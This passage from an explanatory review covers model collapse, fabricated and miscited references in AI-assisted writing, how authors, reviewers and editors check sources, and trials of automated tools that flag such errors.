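Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 publications. In one study, the error of an image generator doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because their definition included any increase in error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic forms of collapse can be avoided under realistic conditions,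 but they consider the loss of rare data a real threat. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

By 2026 researchers broadly agreed about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, and accumulating real data as a way to reduce it. Researchers disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This need not contradict the result on accumulation, since an error that has stopped falling is still bounded. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial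 cases outside those assumptions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. It remains unclear which assumptions fit the training of large commercial models, and experiments with small models cannot settle this.

### Rare facts and outdated facts

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the *Nature* set-up in November with the same small model, OPT-125m, and varied the share of fresh human text in each generation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. It started at 47, and after ten generations the results were:

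| Fresh human text per generation | Perplexity | Rare words still in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Adding some fresh text stopped the decline, but the lineage still lost part of its rare vocabulary. In a similar test on recent research abstracts, with 30 percent fresh text, the additional prediction error was more than twice as large for rare words as for frequent ones. Average scores and fluent prose can both hide such losses. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in language models under repeated retraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are most likely to guess about rare facts. A model that has lost those facts may therefore invent more figures like the 38 percent.

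Filtering the synthetic text can make the problem worse. When Le kept only the half of the output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 percent of the rare words remained, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. Such a filter favours typical sentences, so it can keep a false sentence that sounds ordinary and discard a true one that sounds unusual.

Most work on model collapse assumes that the facts stay the same. Le also built a world of 2,000 invented people, each with a home city, in which some people moved between generations. In the fastest-changing version, 40 percent moved each time. The models trained on 30 percent fresh text, which gave the current cities, and 70 percent text from the previous model. Le compared lineages that began each generation from the original model with lineages that continued from the previous one, and with models that had only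 fresh text:

| | Correct city, nobody moves | Correct city, 40% move | Outdated city, 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin again from the original model | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Continue from the previous model | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Only fresh text | 55% | 53% | at most 3% |

The lineage that continued from the previous model did best when nobody moved, because it retained earlier facts while adding new ones. For the same reason, it retained old addresses after people moved. Each outdated answer was once correct, so a checker who compares it with the older text will find no mistake. Keeping all the old human text, the usual remedy for model collapse, would not solve this problem, because that text contains the old addresses too.

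Someone has to supply the fresh text, and people who can ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves. Le analyses this with a mathematical model in which a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs c. Asking the model costs nothing, but its answer may be wrong. If the model is right more often than 1 − c, people switch to asking it, fresh text becomes scarcer and its accuracy falls. If it is right less often, they switch back. The accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, or 70 percent if finding out costs 0.3. If 5 percent of facts change with each release of the model and copying is otherwise perfect, the share of training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is

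0.05 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 12 percent

In this model, the outcome improves when answers are easy to check. If people can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and look up the truth only when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93 percent. Le has not tested this on real users, and the calculation assumes that anyone who checks a wrong answer recognises the error.

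## Studies of authors, reviewers and editors as checkers

Le's calculation assumes that people check answers when checking takes little effort. Looking up a reference takes only a minute or two, yet fabricated references still get past authors, reviewers and editors. They may look at a false reference and find it convincing, or they may not look at it at all. Training them to spot fabrications would help only in the first case.

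### What researchers report about their own checking

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers how they handle references. They posted a survey link on social media and emailed 300 people from the author lists and programme committees of leading conferences. They received 97 replies and dropped three that contained contradictory answers.

| Question | Who answered | Answers |
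|---|---|---|
| Do you look up a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool? | 75 users of AI tools | 87% always |
| Have you ever pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | All 94 | 59% never, 28% rarely, 14% often |
| Do you check that a cited paper contains the claim? | 84 | 57% every time, 24% most of the time, 17% for critical claims only, 2% rarely |
| Do you check the references when you review a paper? | 30 reviewers | 23% carefully, 60% by skimming, 17% no |
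| Have you clicked a DOI link to see whether a cited paper exists? | 30 reviewers | 7% frequently, 43% occasionally, 30% rarely, 20% never |

The paper's summary reports that 41.5 percent of authors paste reference entries without checking them. This figure combines those who answered "rarely" with those who answered "often", and two-thirds of them chose "rarely". The question also covered any entry from the internet, and most of those entries presumably describe real papers.

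Of the 30 reviewers, 28 said that when they look at references, they look for important work that the authors failed to cite, but only ten said they check whether the cited papers exist. Twenty-four had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

The respondents are not a random sample. 60 of the 94 had published five papers or fewer, and people who care about references were probably more likely to reply. People also tend to overstate their own diligence, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Both biases probably make researchers look more careful than they are, so the reviewers who admit to skimming are more believable than the 87 percent who say they always look up a reference from an AI tool. There were also only 30 reviewers, so even if the sample were random, the share who do not check carefully could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent.

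Xu and colleagues write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates, but none of the 40 questions in their survey measures this.

They also audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61 percent did in 2025. Invalid references include those with badly wrong titles as well as those to works that nobody can trace. Reviewers were therefore missing such errors before ChatGPT existed. One wrong title, for a paper called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, gives the same wrong title. The citing authors may have copied it from there, and they would have had little reason to doubt a record from an official site.

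### What made 100 fabricated references look real

Three to five experts reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero found 100 fabricated references. Ansari sorted these references by their most obvious fault:

| Main fault | References |
|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 |
| Real and false details are mixed | 27 |
| The identifier belongs to a different paper | 4 |
| The model left a template unfilled | 2 |
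| The title is plausible but no such paper exists | 1 |

Ansari also recorded a secondary fault for each reference. For 63 references, this was an invented title that suits the field, and for 29 it was an identifier that belongs to another paper. Including the four in the table, 33 references had an identifier that leads to a real but different work. Others look credible because they name real people. One lists nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers.

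Ansari assigned two faults to each reference, which guaranteed the "critical finding" that every reference combined several faults. The most common pair also describes nearly the same thing twice, since a wholly invented reference must have an invented title. Total fabrications have false identifiers by definition, but one of Ansari's examples has a real identifier. One person sorted the references, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

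Ansari argues from these results that reviewers rely on quick tests, such as whether a title sounds right, a link works or a name is familiar, and that fabrications that combine faults pass several tests at once. The data cannot establish this, because they include no record of what the reviewers did. They also include no genuine references, which have plausible titles and working links too, and no fabricated references that reviewers caught. If realistic details help a fabrication survive review, reviewers should catch crude fabrications more often, but testing this requires both the references they caught and those they missed.

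Some of the evidence suggests that reviewers did not check the references. Even a quick check would have caught one of the two unfilled templates, which names its author as "Firstname Lastname" and ends with a note that the web address is "to be updated". In the GhostCite survey, half of the reviewers rarely or never clicked a DOI link, so a working link could seldom have reassured them. Some authors may also have added references after the reviewers had finished. But GPTZero also found more than 50 fabricated references in papers submitted to another AI conference, ICLR, and reviewers had given some of those papers average ratings of 8 out of 10.

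The realistic details may matter more earlier, when the author decides whether to keep a model's suggestion, but Ansari's data don't settle that either.

### Why several reviewers can miss one reference

Suppose that a paper has 40 references, one of which is fabricated. A reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5 percent chance of finding it. If four reviewers each do this independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

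1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ ≈ 41 percent

If only one reviewer in three looks up any references, in line with the survey, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.125/3)⁴ ≈ 16 percent

One person who looked up all 40 would almost certainly find it, and at two minutes each this would take 80 minutes. Four partial checks are therefore less effective than one complete check, and adding reviewers helps little unless someone is responsible for a complete check. In the survey, 91.5 percent of respondents said authors were mainly responsible for the accuracy of references, and only 3.2 percent said reviewers were.

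People who need to read a cited work are better placed to notice that it does not exist than reviewers, who can judge a paper's methods without looking up every reference. Retraction Watch describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, discovered fake references in a medical paper after a colleague asked for two of the cited articles. Waite opened the journal issues that should have contained them and found different articles.

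Editors do not necessarily check references more carefully, even when they are the authors. In May 2026 the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in their own journal. At least nine of its 31 references cited articles that do not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Nobody has shown that a model wrote these references.

### How often users question a model

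Outside academic publishing, the best large-scale evidence comes from saved conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 percent of these.

Many answers were hard to check. About 31.9 percent appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.33 percent included a written web address. However, the saved records may lack some of the sources that users saw on screen.

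The 28.7 percent is not the share of answers that users verified, because it includes messages such as "Are you sure?", in which users ask the same model to confirm its own answer. The records contain only the conversation, so the figure leaves out searches in another window. It also leaves out every answer to which the user did not reply, so a consultant who copied the 38 percent into the clinic report and closed the chat would not appear in the data.

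Interviews and questionnaires can cover checks made elsewhere, but they depend on honest answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51 percent said they do so selectively and 11 percent said they never do. Those who did not check mostly seemed to lack knowledge of the subject, which would mean that people are least likely to check when they are least able to recognise an error.

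### Whether warnings, explanations and sources help

In experiments on reliance, researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two such studies, one of which combined think-aloud interviews with a large, preregistered controlled experiment. In that study, explanations from the model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that verifiable sources also supported reliance on right answers.

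The other study randomly assigned 400 people to different versions of a model's advice on logic questions from a law-school entrance test and on estimating numbers from images. One version carried a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, and a third implied the answer without stating it. Each version reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

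A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a reader accepts them all. After a warning, the reader rejects a fifth of the answers at random:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| With a warning | 64 | 16 | 20% |

Overreliance falls from 20 accepted wrong answers to 16, but the text the reader keeps is no more accurate. A warning improves the text only if it leads the reader to investigate, or to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. The evidence on highlighting is mixed, since *PaperTrail* also cites a laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors.

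Sources look more useful than warnings because they give the reader something to compare with the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues that made the evidence documents easy to access. They varied the type of explanation, the model's certainty and whether its answer was correct, and concluded that accessible evidence is central to how people judge an answer. But a source helps only if the reader opens it and it does not repeat the error.

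Expertise should help, but many experiments cannot show by how much because their participants come from the general public. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares kinds of supporting information, notes that professional data curators may be less willing than its participants to accept a model's explanation. The NeurIPS reviewers knew a lot about language models, but they could not tell from that knowledge whether a particular paper existed.

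### Checking time and time saved

Some measures that reduce overreliance also slow people down, according to *PaperTrail*. A trial with test questions can measure that delay, but it cannot show whether checking takes more time than a model saves in drafting, because the participants do not draft anything.

Whether checking takes more time than the model saves probably depends on the kind of check. For example, suppose a model saves an author five hours on a literature review with 40 references. Looking up every title, at two minutes each, takes 80 minutes and leaves a saving of more than three and a half hours. If the author also spends 15 minutes on each work checking whether it supports the claim, that takes another ten hours, and the author has lost time overall. An author who wrote the review from sources already read would have done much of that reading anyway. A busy author therefore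 has reason to check only that the works exist, which would catch fabricated references but not miscitations.

Doubtful cases take much longer to check. In the GhostCite audit, 16 people needed about a month to review 2,530 references that software had failed to match, with two people checking each one. They confirmed 739 as invalid.

### Five editorial rounds and 26 quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came out in May 2026. Within a week, *The New York Times* reported that it contained invented quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up, although the book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

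The *Times* reporter found errors by asking for a source and contacting the people quoted. The newspaper's report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, gives several kinds:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" the words that the book attributes to her.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations do not appear in her book and are also wrong about her subject.
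- The data journalism professor Meredith Broussard did say the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview and not in the book cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second.

McIntyre added that the ideas fitted his work, so even an editor who knew that work well might not have noticed anything odd. The number of tracked changes doesn't show how many quotations the editors compared with the originals.

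Rosenbaum recalls that dead links, false DOIs and quotations without a source were easy to catch, while some errors that read cleanly survived. Each round of editing removes the errors that editors recognise, so those that remain tend to look sound. Rosenbaum also says that the AI tools "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could become false after someone had checked it, and only comparing the final text with the sources would have caught the error. Rosenbaum has a reputation to repair, and the account does not show which tool changed which words.

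The book's acknowledgments disclosed the use of ChatGPT and Claude. Disclosure did not prevent the errors, which is a problem for rules that depend on it.

### Journals' disclosure rules

There are good reasons to make authors responsible for checking text written by a model. They know which passages the model wrote, they should have the sources at hand, and the model saves them time. Making this a rule also prevents them from blaming the software.

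In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, He and Bu (2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated from the wording of 5.2 million papers how much of the text was AI-written. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of these required authors to disclose AI use. AI-written text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

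That comparison is a weak test. Almost all the journals that require disclosure allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so their policies were not meant to stop it. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 that He and Bu could read in full, 76 (about 0.1 percent) disclosed AI help with the writing. The share rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in early 2025, when He and Bu's estimate of AI-written content was about 40 times as high. They interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that used AI. The ratio is rough, because their method estimates AI use across groups of papers and cannot identify individual ones. They also searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed disclosures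 made in a cover letter or submission form, as a few journals ask.

About 70 percent of the journals have a policy, and two-thirds of the disclosures came from those journals. This is roughly the share to expect if policies made no difference, provided that journals with and without a policy publish similar numbers of papers.

Authors may not disclose their use of AI because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work, a reason that Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) also emphasises. The rules can also be unclear. Glynn, commenting on the study in Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It recommends detailed disclosure where AI affects methods or analysis, but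 no general duty to disclose help with language or drafting, so that editors can concentrate on the greatest risks to the research.

Both proposals have gaps as ways to catch false statements. In the GhostCite survey, 75 of 86 respondents used AI tools for research. If every author who used AI disclosed it, most papers might carry the label, and it would no longer help reviewers choose which ones to check. But an exemption for drafting would miss the consultant's error, because the false clinic figure came from a draft. He and Bu measured AI use and disclosure rather than errors, so their study does not show whether papers that disclose AI use are more accurate.

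### Suspensions at arXiv

A penalty gives authors a stronger reason to check than a request for disclosure does. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary (Research Information). Dietterich argued that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

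Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces an existing rule. Software identifies suspect papers, and readers can report others. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, which gives each of them a reason to check the others' work. After the one-year ban, some authors must get their papers through peer review elsewhere before submitting them to arXiv, typically for three submissions.

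The high standard of proof protects authors from suspension over an ordinary mistake, but it also means the penalty gives them less reason to check for such mistakes. A wrong percentage or a miscited paper could be an honest human error, while a reference to a work that does not exist is strong evidence of carelessness.

Whether the threat works also depends on the chance of getting caught. In an invented example, an author who skips an 80-minute check has a 20 percent chance of submitting a fabricated reference, and arXiv suspends the authors of 2 percent of such papers. If a suspension is as costly to the author as 300 hours of work, the expected cost of skipping the check is

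0.20 × 0.02 × 300 = 1.2 hours, or 72 minutes

A purely self-interested author would skip the check. If arXiv caught 4 percent of such papers, skipping it would lose the author an expected 144 minutes, and the check would be worthwhile.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson says detection tools soon become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that moderators are also struggling with volume, since submissions have doubled in two years. In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, according to Гоменюк (2026), writing for the Russian science site N + 1. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to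 preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The estimates by Zhao and colleagues cannot show whether the suspensions reduce errors, because their arXiv data end in August 2025, nine months before Dietterich's announcement. A later audit could use the estimates as a baseline, though the cap on submissions would make it harder to tell which rule change had an effect.

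## Trials of automated checking

Penalties such as arXiv's depend on somebody finding the errors. A program can look up every reference in a paper, which few reviewers do, but the errors it finds depend on what it can access. It needs a catalogue or a web connection to check that a cited work exists, the full text to check what the work says, and access to a model to measure that model's uncertainty.

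### Looking up links and references

The simplest check is whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight answered after a single round of searching, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The checking had four steps:

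1. A program extracts every web address from a model's answer.
2. It requests each page, presenting itself as an ordinary browser.
3. It counts a link as broken if the site returns an error or does not respond. It makes an exception for the code that means "access forbidden", because publishers often send that code to programs but not to people.
4. It looks up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If not, the link counts as hallucinated.

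The models' answers to 100 research questions contained about 23,000 links. Five of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Links | Broken | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

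Rao and colleagues report that the deep research agents hallucinated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the ordinary models. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The agents' higher rate may therefore be due to Gemini's agent rather than to deep research in general.

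Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o search preview, had no stale links. Search engines sometimes return pages that have since disappeared, so a model that copies links from search results should have a few. This suggests that the four models wrote their broken links from memory, though each produced only about 300 to 400 links.

The paper's description of its hallucination rates as lower bounds is doubtful. Real pages that the archive never saved count as hallucinated once they go offline, which raises the rate. The exception for forbidden pages lowers the rate only slightly, since just 0.3 percent of 383 such pages were dead when the researchers opened them in a full browser.

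They also gave three models a link checker and let them replace links that failed. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares leave out the 10 to 20 percent of links for which the checker got no clear answer. In a sample of 600 such links from an earlier test, 11 percent were dead. At that rate, another 1 to 2 percent of the links here would be broken. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still not live.

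The trial did not test whether the newly linked pages supported the answers, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a working link to an irrelevant page.

Academic references often have no link, so a program has to search catalogues for the title, authors and year. Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 were fabricated or had faults such as a wrong title or identifier.

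| Tool | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but wrongly flagged half the real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half the faulty references. The ranking could change with other papers, since 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. The false alarms have more general causes, since the tools misread PDFs and the catalogues have gaps and errors. For example, Denny and colleagues found that the publisher's data listed an author called Chesñevar as "Ches nevar".

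A checker can also be too lenient. *CiteCheck* (2026) has a second model review the first model's verdicts, because the first sometimes accepts a reference whose identifier leads to a real paper with a completely different title and authors. The paper includes the second model's full instructions.

In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) added a third verdict, "potential", for doubtful cases. Their tool, CiteTracer, searches its own records, then any links in the reference, then eight catalogues and finally the web, stopping when it finds a match. It compares each detail separately. If an author appears as Kate in the reference and Katherine in the catalogue, it returns "potential" and leaves the decision to a person.

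CiteTracer flagged 929 of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers and marked the other 28 as "potential". That set contained no real references, so the result does not show how often the tool raises false alarms. In another set, which mixed real references with deliberately altered ones, CiteTracer labeled 3.3 percent of the real ones as hallucinated when it worked from clean bibliographic files and 6.8 percent when it worked from PDFs.

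A checker's results on altered references can be a poor guide to its results on ordinary ones. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on a set that included machine-made fabrications and on a set of references from actual papers. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second, or 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94 percent of the real references in the first set and 26 percent in the second. The researchers also observed that chat versions of such models did not reliably search the web, even when told to.

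Shi and colleagues nevertheless regard the two sets as consistent, partly because GPTZero's checker caught 72 percent of the fabrications in both. That comparison leaves out the real references, on which GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17 to 47 percent. The researchers' own tool was steadier, with false-alarm rates of 4 and 5 percent.

### Checking claims against sources

All of these tools would approve the clinic report if it credited the 38 percent to the ministry's real survey. To catch that miscitation, a program has to read the survey. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, present a tool for this:

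1. It finds each sentence with a citation and works out which words belong to which reference.
2. It confirms that the cited work exists and looks for a free copy.
3. GPT-5.6 Terra reads the work and picks out the passages that bear on the claim.
4. In the same pass, the model decides whether the passages support the claim, support part of it, contradict it or leave the matter open.

The tool loses cases at several of these steps. It obtained the full text of 57.6 percent of 992 references, ranging from 86 percent in computer science to 35 percent in biomedicine. More than half of the missing works had no free copy. In a test with full papers, the three passages the model ranked highest included a relevant one for 68 percent of claims.

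On eight complete manuscripts, the tool's verdict matched a human annotator's for 71 percent of 145 citations. In most of the disagreements, the tool's verdict was "partially supported" and the annotator's was "supported". The annotator judged the claims without seeing the tool's verdicts, but started from the passages the tool proposed. This may have hidden some cases in which the tool missed the decisive passage. A typical manuscript took 11 minutes to check.

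It can also be hard to tell which part of a sentence a reference is meant to support. Suppose the clinic report contains the sentence "Rural health care needs more money, since 38 percent of clinics lack reliable electricity [12]". The survey needs to support only the percentage, not the demand for money. A program that searches the survey for the whole sentence may return a passage about budgets instead of the one that gives the percentage.

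In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model rewrite the claim first. The model keeps only the part that the reference should support, rephrases it as a statement about the cited study, and joins separate points with "and". The result here would be "The study found that 38 percent of clinics lack reliable electricity". For citations in information science, combining this rewriting with a model-based search improved the scores of 18 judging programs by 10 to 12 percent on average. Most of the gain came from better evidence, so a stronger judge helps little if the search returns the wrong passage.

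Other systems split a text into single claims and check each one. Any claim lost in the split goes unchecked. In a sample from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit of Google's overviews, the split lost about 17 percent of the facts.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, took searching out of the test by handing the relevant passage to eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 1,453 citations, mostly from machine-learning papers, and 949 of these were wrong, usually because a researcher had distorted them on purpose. The models were good at separating right from wrong, with scores above 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. They were much worse at naming the kind of error:

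| Kind of error | Scores of the eight models |
|---|---|
| The source contains nothing on the claim | 0.92–0.99 |
| A number is wrong | 0.73–0.87 |
| The claim is broader than the finding | 0.28–0.53 |
| The source supports only part of the claim | 0.19–0.43 |
| The error fits no other category | Near 0 for almost all |

A low score here may mean that the models noticed a fault but gave it the wrong name, not that they accepted the citation. But 431 of the 949 wrong citations were of the easiest kind, in which the source contains nothing on the claim. If the set had included more overstatements and half-supported claims, the models would probably also have scored lower on telling right citations from wrong ones.

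The models also tended to correct odd phrases without mentioning it before they judged the citation. One such phrase in the test was "human-made consciousness", used in place of "artificial intelligence". A checker that makes such corrections could read "vegetative electron microscopy" as "scanning electron microscopy" and approve it.

Even a perfect claim checker compares a sentence only with the source it cites. If a student's thesis cites the newspaper for the 38 percent, the checker would accept the claim because the newspaper does support it. In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model follow a claim back through several citations, which could help with such chains. But this chain ends at the charity's report, which gives no source for the figure.

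### Signals from the model

Some methods need no source because they measure how unsure the model is. The best known is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. A program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "38 percent" and "38 in every 100" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. This entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers.

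For example, a program asks ten times what share of the province's clinics lack reliable electricity. Four answers give 38 percent, four give 21 and two give 45. The entropy is

0.4 × 1.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.52 bits

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Four give 38 percent, four give 21, two give 45 | 1.52 bits |
| Nine give 38 percent, one gives 21 | 0.47 bits |
| All ten give 38 percent | 0 |
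| All ten give 21 percent | 0 |

If the program flags anything above 1 bit, it catches only the first case. The last two get the same score, although one answer is false and the other true. A model can repeat an error consistently because its training data contained it, because the fact has changed since, or because every search returns the same newspaper article.

Naser gave the models each request for references three times. Of the references that a model gave at least twice, 88.9 percent matched a real paper. Some of the rest were probably real papers with garbled details. A related method is to ask a model repeatedly who wrote a paper it has cited. According to Rao and colleagues, Ayush Agrawal and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave inconsistent author lists for invented papers but accurate ones for real papers.

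Semantic entropy also raises false alarms when a question has several right answers. It helps little after publication, because an editor who receives the clinic report does not know which model wrote the figure or what the consultant asked it.

Other researchers look for signs of error inside the model, which could make repeated questions unnecessary. They record the model's internal activity while it writes true and false statements, and train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku identified one possible signal, the circuit that makes the model decline questions unless it recognises a name. In 2026 Yuefei Chen and colleagues traced errors in individual details of fabricated references to specific neurons. Denny and colleagues cite the Chen team's finding that models get authors wrong far more often than other details. A tool based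 on this work might warn a user while the model is still writing an author's name.

Outsiders cannot see the internal activity of most commercial models, so only the developers could offer such a warning. A probe learns from examples labelled true or false, so it may miss kinds of error missing from those examples. If a model learned a false statement the same way it learned true ones, there may be no difference to detect. Guo and Li argue that limited memory leads a model to give some false statements the same confidence as facts, which points to the same problem.

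### Where the text came from

An AI-writing detector uses a text's wording to estimate whether a model wrote it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices so that software with the right key can recognise the output. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, listing the tools used to make or change it.

None of these shows whether a statement is true, because both people and models write true and false sentences. Badalova and Mayr consider AI-text detectors such as Pangram unsuitable for checking references because the detectors do not look anything up. An error can also remain after the signs of its origin are gone, as when a journalist repeats the 38 percent in a new sentence that lacks the watermark.

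Naser trained a small program to recognise fabricated references from their text alone. When given one fabricated and one real reference from a model not used in its training, the program rated the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to replace looking them up.

Knowing the origin of a text can help in the same way. The organisers of ICLR warn that extensive or careless use of language models often leads to false claims and hallucinated references, so an editor with little time could start by checking papers that show signs of such use. Origin also matters when someone counts sources, since several model-written pages may derive from one original. Developers can also use such signs to limit the amount of model-written text in their training data.

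### When most flags are wrong

A checker can be accurate and still be wrong in most of its flags, because fabricated references are rare. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 references are fabricated, and that a checker catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- fabricated references flagged: 300 × 0.95 = 285
- real references flagged: 99,700 × 0.01 = 997

The checker raises 1,282 flags, and 285 of them, or about 22 percent, are right. It misses 15 fabricated references.

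Most of the false-alarm rates in the trials were higher than 1 percent. The last column of this table applies three of them to the same 100,000 references:

| Checker and test | Fabrications caught | Real references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 22% |
| Li and colleagues, altered references in clean files | 99.8% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Shi and colleagues, references from papers | 95% | 5.2% | 5% |
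| GPT-5.2, the same references from papers | 78% | 48% | 0.5% |

In Shi and colleagues' own test, three-quarters of their tool's flags were right, because 14 percent of the references were faulty. They counted references as faulty if the work was made up or if it was real but cited with wrong details. Wrong details are more common than complete fabrications, so more of the flags would be useful to a user who wants to correct both.

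A checker can be useful even when only a small share of its flags are correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the 1,282 flags in the example take about 107 hours. Looking up all 100,000 references at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. The danger is that someone will act on the flags without checking them. For this reason, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which reports a small pilot study for assessing computing dissertations, recommends manual review over automatic rejection.

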